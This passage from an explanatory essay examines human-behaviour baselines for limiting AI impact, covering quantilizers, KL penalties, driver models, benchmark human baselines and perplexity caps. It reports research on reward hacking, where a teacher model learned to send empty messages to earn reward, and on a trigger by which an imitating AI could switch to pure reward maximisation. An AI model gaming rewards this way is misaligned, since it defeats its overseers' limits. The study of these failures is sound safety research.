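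In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), started a discussion about what people should be compared with. If they are compared with someone who does nothing from now on, any driver who stays awake has a large impact, because the alternative is falling asleep at the wheel. Krakovna suggested comparing the driver with someone who never left the garage. Shah asked when the inaction should begin for a human. He also objected that the roads would always be empty in this comparison, so every driver would count as impacted by all the others, who prevent them from driving at 120 miles per hour.

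Shah preferred to compare what an agent does with what people expected it to do, though he offered this as an account of what feels like an impact, not as a penalty for AI. Krakovna replied that expectations are hard to obtain and may not be well defined. Someone can be surprised by a friend's behaviour and also think they should have seen it coming.

In the same discussion, Turner suggested a simpler substitute, which is to train a "dumber" policy to do what normally happens and measure the AI's impact against that. For a car, the policy might be to stay in lane, keep a safe distance and stop at red lights. This requires much less information than a full model of human drivers. But the policy may be a poor guide when a child runs into the road. If it only brakes, swerving to avoid the child would count as an impact.

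Designers who use a fuller model of human behaviour must decide how to combine people's choices. Suppose half of all drivers take an exit that leads to one town, and the other half continue to another. After either choice, one town is reachable in time and the other isn't. Averaged over drivers, each town has an attainable utility of 0.5, so taking the exit and driving on each have an impact of 0.5. Every driver appears to have a large impact, despite doing what half the population does. The designers can avoid this by comparing the AI's action with the most similar choice that people commonly make, but they then have to decide what counts as common.

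Krakovna also stressed that a comparison policy is supposed to describe what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalised for effects it didn't cause. It isn't meant to describe what should happen, but human behaviour is easily mistaken for both. If most drivers exceed the speed limit, an AI is judged to have an impact when it obeys the law but not when it speeds with them. An AI that notices pedestrians sooner than people do is also judged to have an impact. Shutdown could be a problem too, because a human driver has no off-switch. If the comparison is with someone who keeps driving, an AI that lets people turn it off may seem to have a large impact.

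Armstrong and Levinstein considered measuring the impact of an AI that gives advice against a world where the AI is off and a person or chatbot writes the message instead. The existence of a sensible message would then not itself count as an impact. But an AI designed to match that world has an incentive to imitate the person or chatbot perfectly and do nothing more.

Armstrong and Levinstein's solution is to compare only the worlds in which the advice succeeds. For example, the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, someone picks a stock at random. Later, the owners announce whether the recommended stock did better than all the others. The AI then has to make the world in which its advice succeeded resemble the world in which the random pick was lucky. It is not penalised for choosing the best stock, but it is penalised for anything else that would make the two worlds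 differ, such as taking over the stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump", because the AI raises the probability of a result that people could have reached by luck. In this example, a perfect forecaster makes success a thousand times as likely as a random pick does.

### Choosing among plans that people might make

A different design limits how much more often the AI may choose a plan than people would, instead of scoring the plan's impact. Jessica Taylor's "quantilizers" are the best-known version. MIRI, the research institute where she then worked, announced them in *New paper* (2015). Her example of the danger is an AI that trades stocks to make money, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

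A quantilizer starts with a human distribution, which gives the probability that a person would choose each possible plan. It ranks the plans by how well they should do at the task, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to its human probability. Each plan it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. Therefore

P(the AI's plan is catastrophic) ≤ P(a human plan is catastrophic) / q

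Suppose one human plan in a million is catastrophic, so that a billion plans would include 1,000 catastrophic ones. The highest-scoring thousandth contains a million plans, and in the worst case all 1,000 catastrophic plans are among them. An AI that picks at random from that million then has a one in a thousand chance of picking a catastrophic plan. An agent that simply chose the highest-scoring plan would be certain to cause a catastrophe if that plan were one of the 1,000.

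| Fraction kept (q) | How much likelier a plan can become | Highest risk of catastrophe | Average rank of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1 time | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50th percentile |
| Top half | 2 times | 1 in 500,000 | 75th percentile |
| Top hundredth | 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5th percentile |
| Top thousandth | 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 99.95th percentile |

A quantilizer that keeps all the plans imitates people. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor proved quantilizing gets the best task performance possible when no action may become more than a given number of times more likely than it is in human behaviour. For example, suppose people are equally likely to choose any of ten plans. If no plan's probability may more than double, an agent does best by giving each of the five highest-scoring plans a 20% chance, as a quantilizer does when it keeps the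 top half.

The guarantee is strong for rare catastrophes but weak for common faults. If one person in a thousand would skip a safety check to save time, and skipping it improves the task score, the top-scoring thousandth of plans could all skip it. An AI choosing from those plans would then skip the check every time.

One of Turner's readers proposed the doubling rule as a standalone impact measure. If no plan becomes more than twice as likely as it would be without the AI, the AI has applied at most one "bit" of optimisation. The reader thought one bit was plenty for a stock trader, who could get very rich just by eliminating the unprofitable half of strategies. Keeping only the top thousandth of strategies would take about ten bits.

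The strength of the limit depends greatly on what counts as a plan. If the rule applies to a whole month of trading, no sequence of trades for the month can become more than twice as likely. If it applies separately to each of 20 daily trades, a sequence can become 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. A sequence that one person in a million would choose could then become almost certain, even though the AI obeyed the rule every day.

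Turner had two further doubts about quantilizers. The first was that if an AI already has a lot of power, a larger share of its possible plans may be catastrophic. For example, "restart all the machines" is a harmless plan for someone in a small office but not for someone who controls a power grid. The second was where the human distribution would come from, and how anyone could know that it was safe to sample from.

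### Staying close to an imitation of people

In practice, designers would have to estimate the human distribution by training a model to predict what people do. Language models are the main example. Developers first train a base model to predict human writing, then train it further to earn a reward. Many of them penalise the new model for moving away from the base model. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

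KL(AI, base) = Σ P_AI(plan) × ln[P_AI(plan) / P_base(plan)]

The result, measured in nats, is the average evidence an AI's choices give an observer that the AI made them rather than the base model. For a quantilizer that keeps the top thousandth, it is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

Because KL divergence is an average, a limit on it restrains rare catastrophes less than a limit on each plan does. The doubling rule, which limits each plan, keeps the divergence at or below 0.69 nats (ln 2) and lets the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe rise to at most two in a million. A limit of 0.69 nats alone lets that probability reach nearly 7%, if the AI otherwise behaves exactly as people do.

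Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, identify a deeper problem: an AI that stays close to an imitation of people can still be far from people. Suppose people never do a certain thing, but the imitator was trained on too few examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in a million. An AI that does it one time in a million is at zero distance from the imitator but infinitely far from people.

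They then prove that this gap can undo the limit entirely when the imitator is an ideal Bayesian reasoner that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen. One such explanation is "people behave normally until the first time it snows in July, then do whatever maximises the reward". Until it snows in July, this makes the same predictions as "people behave normally", so no amount of data from ordinary days can refute it. If the imitator gives this explanation a probability of one in a million, an AI that switches to maximising reward after the snow adds at most 13.8 nats (ln 1,000,000) to its total measured divergence from the imitator, however long it continues.

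Simple explanations start with higher probabilities, and maximising a reward is simple to describe. The AI therefore needs only a simple event that has never happened. More training data leaves fewer such events, but Cohen and colleagues show that the safe limit rises extremely slowly as the data grows. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

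To look for the effect in practice, they trained an AI to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Both the student and the teacher's base model were Mixtral, an open language model. The teacher was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and its total divergence from the base model was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Switching to empty messages used much of the budget at the start, but continuing to send them used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only part of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the base model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons and to those of the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

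A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the AI's behaviour probably differed more from that of real people than from that of the base model, which imitates them. Silence was just as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence, since a low limit on each word can still allow a large total.

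The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out, but the proof requires a behaviour that is simple because it is optimal, and silence was simple for other reasons. It was also no worse than rude. Cohen and colleagues considered 2024 models too weak to show the full failure, and the ideal reasoner in their proof can't be built.

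They recommend a more pessimistic imitator, which keeps every explanation of human behaviour that is still credible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. For example, three models of a driver might give probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 for staying in lane, and 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 for overtaking. The imitator uses 0.80 and 0.05, and asks a person for help in the remaining 15% of cases. If one of the credible explanations is true, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than people do, so an AI that stays close to it also stays close to people and cannot do anything they would never do.

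Cohen and colleagues prove that the pessimistic imitator's requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a workable approximation of it, and a driver at highway speed can't always wait for an answer.

Later work supports the view that starting from human behaviour is not enough without a firm limit on how far an AI moves from it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies an optimiser that starts with a probability distribution and gives more weight to high-scoring options as its "optimizing power" grows. In the usual form, the optimiser multiplies each option's probability by e^(power × score), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. An AI that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty shifts probability in the same way, and a weaker penalty corresponds to more power.

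Suppose an ordinary plan scores 0.5 and a catastrophic plan scores 1, and people choose the catastrophic plan once in a million times. At a power of 10, the catastrophic plan has a probability of about 0.00015. This rises to about 0.02 at a power of 20 and more than 0.99 at 40. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves that some scoring rules lead to catastrophe in the limit even when they meet strong conditions on how well they match human values across all possible states.

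### What each design needs to know

The three designs ask for different information and make different mistakes.

| Design | What the designers need | Harm it can allow | Benefit it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on impact | Impact scores for people and the AI on the same scale | Unusual harm with a low score, such as toxic waste | A large rescue |
| Human comparison policy | What people would do in each situation the AI meets | Harm that people do routinely, such as speeding | Noticing a pedestrian sooner than people do |
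| Limit on departure from human plans | How often people choose each plan, including very rare ones | A fault that a few people have and the task rewards | A plan that nobody would think of |

Only the limit on departure works without a list of auxiliary goals, which is a considerable advantage because so much of a person's impact score depends on that list. However, the designers can't work out the risk for a given q unless they know how many human plans are catastrophic, and Turner argued that defining a catastrophe without reference to particular values already requires an understanding of impact. Catastrophic plans may also be so rare that the designers never see one, whereas a 95th percentile depends on fairly common behaviour.

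The designers could combine a cap with a quantilizer. They would first discard the 5% of human plans with an impact above 0.12, then sample from the top thousandth of the rest. A remaining plan could become about 1,053 times as likely as it is among people, instead of 1,000 times. If the cap removes every catastrophic plan, the risk falls from at most one in a thousand to zero. If it removes none of them, the maximum risk rises only to about 1.05 in a thousand, so adding an unreliable cap would reduce safety very little.

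## Estimating the human level from data

The inbox AI's cap of 0.12 was invented. A company that tried to measure the cap instead could get it wrong by a large factor just by recording the wrong people.

### Whose work to record

Suppose the company records the behaviour of a new employee and an experienced administrator. The new employee sometimes deletes the wrong messages. The administrator rarely does, but she writes rules that redirect everybody's mail, so her ordinary work may have more impact than the new employee's mistakes. Expertise can therefore raise the human reference level as well as lower it.

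Recording only careful people seems safer, as long as the company identifies them by something other than impact, such as how often colleagues had to repair their work. If it picked the employees with the lowest impact scores, the limit would be low regardless of how much impact careful people normally have.

The employees also need the same task and tools as the AI. An administrator's password lets someone wipe the archive with one command, which a person who can only answer messages cannot do. If only the AI has the password, the employees' records contain no evidence of how people behave with that much access.

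The recording must also last long enough to include rare but ordinary work. A company that records three weeks in March will miss its yearly December clear-out, and an AI held to the resulting limit could not help with that work. The company also cannot get a yearly limit by multiplying a daily one by 250 working days, because some effects cancel out, as when the carpenter lent his planks and took them back.

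### Averages and extremes

A few people probably affect others far more than everyone else does. If so, the choice of statistic matters a great deal. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people work in education. Over a term, each of 940 driving instructors has a total effect of 2 on other people's abilities, each of 59 headteachers has an effect of 20, and one official has an effect of 2,000.

| Rule for setting the limit | Limit | People who exceed it |
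|---|---|---|
| Median | 2 | All the headteachers and the official |
| Mean | 5.06 | All the headteachers and the official |
| 95th percentile | 20 | The official |
| Maximum | 2,000 | Nobody |

The mean is also hard to estimate. If researchers pick 100 of these people at random, they miss the official nine times out of ten and get a mean of about 3. If they include the official, they get about 23, so they almost never get close to the true mean of 5.06. The median is much more stable, since practically every sample gives 2. The 95th percentile is 2 in some samples and 20 in others, because only 6% of the town has an effect of 20 or more.

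Comparing the AI only with people who do the same job removes most of the spread. An AI that teaches driving would get a limit of 2, whichever row of the table the designers choose. But the narrower the job, the fewer people there are to record, and only one person in this town does the official's job.

### What a clean record rules out

Researchers may record thousands of working days without seeing a catastrophe. If each day has a probability p of catastrophe and the days are independent, the chance of seeing none in n days is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

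(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 days without a catastrophe, researchers can rule out only daily rates above 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, they would still have a 37% chance of seeing none over that period.

This is a serious problem for quantilizers, whose safety depends on how rarely people choose catastrophic plans. The earlier example assumed one catastrophic plan in a million. Confirming that rate would take 3 million clean days, or about 12,000 years of work at 250 days a year. With only 10,000 clean days, the designers would have to allow for a rate of 3 in 10,000. A quantilizer that keeps the top thousandth of plans can multiply that rate by 1,000, so the designers could promise only that the risk of catastrophe is at most 30%.

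The days in a real study would not be independent either, because each employee contributes many of them. If one person in a hundred would wipe the archive after a bad enough quarrel, a study of 50 employees has a 61% chance of including no such person, however many days it lasts.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and can supply some of the missing data. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) draws on a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving over two years. A search of the study's records found 685 conflicts with a car that was changing lanes or merging, only three of which were crashes. In an office, a near miss might be someone telling the system to delete the archive and then clicking "cancel". Near misses are informative about catastrophes only if researchers know how often near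 misses turn into catastrophes, which they may not know for kinds of catastrophe that have never happened.

### Errors in the model

Video of an employee reorganising folders does not show what her colleagues could have achieved if she had been idle all day. Researchers have to estimate that with a model of the office, and the model's errors carry over into the limit on the AI's impact.

Even errors that are equally likely in both directions make human impact look too large, because the impact formula takes absolute values. Suppose an action changes nothing, but the estimate of its effect on each goal has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of σ. The average score is then

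σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With a σ of 0.05, an action with no effect scores 0.04, a third of the inbox AI's allowance. Adding goals does not help, because each goal contributes its own positive error. Researchers can reduce the error by averaging many estimates of each difference before taking the absolute value.

Scoring the AI's plans with the same model inflates their scores too, so part of the error cancels. The rest may not cancel, because the AI chooses among many plans and will tend to favour those whose impact the model underestimates, whereas the recorded employees did not choose their plans by the model's scores.

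If human behaviour is the comparison policy, the designers also need a model of people, and such models can be very poor. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a test on a narrow task with plenty of data. Researchers fitted a published driver model to each of 3,279 real lane changes, then put it in the same situations. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases. An AI that changes lanes normally would seem to have an enormous impact compared with a simulated driver that crashes that often. If researchers used the simulated drivers to set a cap on impact, the cap would allow many crashes.

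### The careful and competent driver

Regulators of automated driving have had to turn "as good as a person" into something they can test. They could require a low accident rate, and *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that a 2022 EU regulation sets its target in accidents per hour. But if the target were one serious accident in 10 million hours, the 3/n rule would require 30 million hours without a serious accident, or about 3,400 cars driving day and night for a year.

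UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires the automated car to avoid any collision that a "competent and careful human driver" could have avoided. Regulators can judge which collisions those are by simulating a human driver in three kinds of situation: another car cuts in, a car ahead moves aside to reveal a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

The regulation offers two driver models, both of which can brake but not steer. In the simpler one, the simulated driver notices a car cutting in when it strays more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The braking reaches its full deceleration of 7.6 m/s² within 0.6 seconds. The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, grades the danger continuously.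 It slows gently at up to 4 m/s² when a situation starts to look risky and brakes at up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent.

These parameters determine which crashes count as preventable. Suppose an automated car is travelling 10 m/s faster than a car that cuts in ahead of it. Under the simpler model, avoiding a collision requires a gap of about 21 metres. If the reaction time were half a second shorter, 16 metres would be enough. A crash that began with a gap of 18 metres would therefore count as preventable only with the shorter reaction time. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no reasons for the values it uses, although Japan's car manufacturers' association has published some background.

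Olleja and colleagues tested whether the models behave like careful people, using 38 real near-crashes in which a car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. They removed the driver's braking from each recording and let a model respond instead, while the other car followed its original path. The simpler model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model braked much earlier than people did, perhaps because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. The comparison slightly favours people, since it includes only events in which the driver avoided crashing. But crashes made up less than 0.5% of the 685 events, so excluding them cannot easily explain the simpler model's three crashes in 38 cases.

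A regulator who relied on the simpler model would excuse an automated car for crashes that real drivers avoided. An impact limit could likewise be too lenient if designers based it on simulated employees who were clumsier than real ones.

Other disputes concern the situations in which regulators test the cars. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared real traffic with the regulation's simplified versions, which reduce each situation to a few numbers, and found that the choice of numbers significantly changes the results. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, object that virtual tests mostly concern avoiding collisions, which is only part of driving well. Two car industry bodies, CLEPA and OICA, also set out concerns about a proposed performance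 model in a July 2021 paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*.

Regulators may be moving away from a single official driver model. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to UN guidance that treats the careful and competent driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and could use a simulated driver, rules of good behaviour or both. No method would be preferred in advance.

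Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also leaves the details open. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. The Act therefore uses human driving both as a level to reach and as part of a comparison with what would otherwise happen. These two meanings of "baseline" are easily confused in work on impact.

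Designers could base an impact limit on careful people instead of average ones and set it separately for each situation, as the driving rules do. An AI caretaker could then have one limit for ordinary days and another for burst pipes, based on what a careful caretaker would do in each case. The driving rules are less help with scoring, because a caretaker who changes more than usual may be doing a better job or a worse one. In driving, almost everyone agrees on what a crash is and that fewer are better, so regulators are happy for a car to do better than the human driver.

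### Human baselines in tests of AI

AI researchers often compare a model's test score with a human baseline, which is people's scores on the same test. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 of these baselines and found widespread weaknesses. Some samples were too small or unrepresentative to support claims about people in general, and some reports left out details needed to judge the comparison.

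In a later audit, *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a numerical score. Only one reported the time limit for its human participants, and only one reported their screen resolution. Someone with two seconds and a low-resolution screen may do much worse than someone with a minute and a high-resolution one, so human scores are hard to interpret without these details.

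*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers disclose the number of participants in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why.

The same list would suit a study of human impact, although impact differs from skill. A careless chemist with access to a plant's valves could affect other people far more than a brilliant one who only reads. A study of impact would therefore also need to report participants' permissions, the goals it covered and what it assumed an idle person would have done. It would need to measure people in their usual surroundings too, because someone taking a test alone can show skill but can't affect a colleague's plans, for example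 by taking the last meeting room.

### A limit relative to people

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, on the grounds that AI should increase human empowerment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit or name anyone to enforce it.

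They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models this way, and had published OpenAI's figures. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the figures cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code, and the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

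Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the disclosure but lists three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that developers measure loss before the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

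| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also objects, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026, in Chinese), that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track what models can do after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

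Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming the measure. A developer could train a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot this trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm, because it would slow progress and developers could improve the rule later.

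In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among openly available reasoning models, the capabilities of those with the same perplexity have risen about half as fast as those of the best models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly if the cap made other kinds of training the only way to improve.

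OpenAI's figures do not include a human score, so they cannot show how far any model is above or below people. An impact measure could allow that comparison, because researchers can in principle score a person and an AI on the same goals. But it could share the weakness that Kaplan found in loss. A limit works only if dangerous systems score highly on the measure it uses, and o3 does not show up on a chart of loss, just as the carpenter's theft did not show up in a measure of his own abilities.

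### Side effects that people tolerate

Instead of measuring human impact, designers could ask people what they would accept from a machine. *Understanding User Attitudes Towards Negative Side Effects of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein, 2021) reports two surveys with 183 respondents each, one about a robot vacuum cleaner and one about a self-driving car. Respondents were generally willing to tolerate side effects that did not threaten safety, but they wanted the system to minimize them. Many would help by giving feedback or rearranging their surroundings. They would lose trust in a system that failed to reduce its side effects over time.

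These answers fit poorly with a single fixed limit. Respondents cared about the kind of side effect as well as its size, and they expected the machine to improve, whereas a human reference level changes only if people do. The surveys also measured attitudes to imagined systems, and covered the views of users rather than bystanders, who may be less tolerant of a car that saves someone else time.

The respondents also did not judge the same side effect from a machine and from a person. A simple experiment could test this by telling half the participants that a human cleaner had scratched a table leg and the other half that a robot had. If they forgave the cleaner more readily, a robot held to the human level would still do damage that its owners considered unacceptable.

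## Whether a human-sized limit would keep an AI safe and useful

Suppose a company overcame all these problems and knew exactly how much impact a careful employee has. To use that figure as a limit, the company would still have to assume that an AI with the same impact is about as safe as the employee, and that the AI could do enough within the limit to be worth running.

### Cures and poisons

Impact scores ignore the direction of a change, so a doctor's treatment that raises a patient's average ability to reach goals by 0.3 gets the same score as a poison that lowers it by 0.3. A limit that allows the doctor's ordinary work therefore also allows the poison.

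Designers could distinguish gains from losses by taking a separate limit for each from doctors' records. If doctors rarely lower anyone's ability by more than 0.02, a loss limit of 0.02 would rule out the poison. It would also rule out most surgery if the designers measured patients the day after the operation. A generous limit on gains would let an AI teach a burglar to pick locks.

Rohin Shah doubts that any formula can tell good changes from bad ones without drawing on human values. He argued that no impact measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophic plan and still let the AI do useful work. A measure that forbids every action meets the first two conditions but makes the AI useless. Shah had no proof, but he found the argument strong enough to want every new proposal to explain why it doesn't apply. Victoria Krakovna said on AXRP (2021) that she pretty much agreed.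 Daniel Filan had asked her how a hurricane deliberately sent into a major city differs from other side effects, except that people care about it more.

Turner replied that people often mistake "I don't see how to do it" for "it can't be done", and that similar predictions about impact measures had already turned out wrong. He also said that nobody had named a goal that an AUP agent couldn't pursue in some low-impact way. Shah proposed the goal of designing a robot to care for elderly people. He expected that either the agent couldn't do this, or a penalty light enough to allow it would also allow a catastrophe when the agent had some other goal.

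Turner's other reply was that the need for approval would lead an agent to respect some human values. An agent that expects people to switch it off for doing things they dislike has a reason not to do them, even if nobody has told it what people value. Shah accepted that this helps, but only where people's reactions affect the agent's prospects. The agent couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even if it knew that everyone wanted it to. And the more designers rely on approval, the more their measure depends on human values. Turner later called Shah's three conditions "about right" as aims for the field. In 2020 he estimated a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

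A human baseline doesn't meet the first condition, freedom from human values, but this may be a worthwhile trade-off. Krakovna argued that such freedom isn't very important in itself. People's conduct reflects their values; for example, doctors hardly ever poison their patients.

How much an AI inherits from human behaviour depends on its design. A cap on impact reduces thousands of doctors' decisions to one number, which records how much the doctors changed but not that they were healing people. A quantilizer uses the plans themselves, so an AI that chooses among doctors' plans will rarely come across one that poisons a patient. But its designers need a good model of what doctors do, and building one could be nearly as hard as teaching the AI doctors' values.

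### What holds people back

People's impact is also tolerable because they get tired, their neighbours object, and they can be sued. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that most laws assume human abilities and limits, and that legislators expected them to be only partly enforced. Some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a diner who books two restaurants and cancels one causes little trouble, but if every diner's AI books twenty and cancels nineteen, restaurants can't tell how many people are coming.

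Punishment may not work on an AI either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that sanctions change people's conduct through their bodies, assets and feelings, none of which an AI agent has in the usual sense. The person responsible for the agent can be punished, but can't supervise every action at machine speed. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) finds that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement people use to govern human agents have no simple counterpart for AI agents.

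*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a test of punishment in a simulated society of language-model agents. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. But 54 of the 57 sanctions went to a single agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to create conflict. Anchor treated being reported as more of the conflict it wanted. The result is weak evidence about agents with ordinary instructions, but it supports the paper's suggestion that deterrence depends on what an agent has been told to want.

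The best reply also rests on that dependence. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should sanction AI agents directly, because a competent agent will refrain from harm if the sanction would set back its goal. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) is less confident, because designers may not want to build in sanctions that cost money, people may be unable to disable an agent more capable than they are, and the agent's motives may differ greatly from theirs. The paper considers designing agents that accept the law as their own standard, and so comply even when nobody would punish them. Courts can also hold the owners liable. In one of the studies in *Guardrails Between Agents*, an operator, not an agent, did the cheating.

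Laws and neighbours affect the level of human impact by deterring people from some harmful acts, which lowers the recorded impact, and by repairing harm afterwards. A limit based on those records applies the same restraint to an AI, but it can't repair harm.

The carpenter who stole his neighbour's planks lowered the neighbour's ability by 0.80 across five goals. If the police return stolen planks within a week in nine cases out of ten, a thief's expected impact a week later is only 0.08. An AI that hides the planks where nobody will find them still has an impact of 0.80. A company with a limit of 0.12 will reject the AI's plan if it predicts this. But if the company assumes in its model of the town that the police recover planks from AIs as often as from people, it will score the theft at 0.08 and allow it.

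### A hundred thousand copies

A company can run 100,000 copies of an AI, each within one person's limit, but it can't copy its best administrator. Suppose each copy books and moves medical appointments for its user, and changes the average resident's chance of seeing a doctor this week by 0.00001. If all the copies lower the chance, it falls by 1.0, so even residents who were certain to get an appointment no longer can. If each copy is equally likely to raise or lower it, independently of the others, most of the changes cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.003.

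For N copies that each have an effect of size x, in a random direction, the typical total (the root mean square) is

x × √(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the effects of any two copies. With 100,000 copies, even a slight tendency to push the same way makes a large difference.

| Correlation between copies | Typical total, compared with one copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 316 times |
| 0.0001 | About 1,050 times |
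| 0.01 | About 10,000 times |
| 0.68 | About 82,000 times |
| 1 | 100,000 times |

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of agents built on the same model, which made ten such agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. For agents built on different models, the correlation was about 0.40. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, though some of the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

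Copies of an AI can make the same forecasting errors without having the same effects on people's abilities. For example, two copies that misjudge the same election could still book appointments for users who want opposite things. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions are included. If every question has an obvious answer, near-total agreement is no sign of a problem. Still, the evidence makes a correlation of exactly zero hard to believe, and the table shows how small a correlation is enough to matter.

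The effects of people's actions also add up, as when many drive to work at the same time, so the fair comparison is between 100,000 copies of an AI and 100,000 people. If the copies replace 100,000 receptionists and behave just as they did, the total effect doesn't change. It grows if the copies are more alike than the receptionists were, or if cheap copies take on work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

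A shared budget could limit the copies' total impact. Dividing one employee's 0.12 equally among 100,000 copies would leave each with 0.0000012, too little to do anything useful. Limiting the net change in each goal across all the copies would be better, because one copy's cancelled appointment would then offset another's booking. Someone would have to track these changes, and if models from different companies affect a goal in the same direction, the tracking would have to cover all of them.

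Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, show how a small group of robots could share a penalty. Warehouse robots that are harmless alone can block a corridor when several of them carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor scores the joint side effect, then divides the penalty in proportion to

½ × (largest possible penalty + amount by which this robot alone could have reduced the penalty)

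Suppose two robots with large shelves and one with a small shelf block the corridor, which incurs the maximum penalty of 10. If either large shelf had been small, people could have got through and the penalty would have been 0. The formula gives 10, 10 and 5, so the robots receive penalties of 4, 4 and 2. The third robot is penalised even though it couldn't have helped. Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation and with mobile robots. It relies on a monitor that already has a specification of what counts as a side effect, which impact measures are meant to work without.

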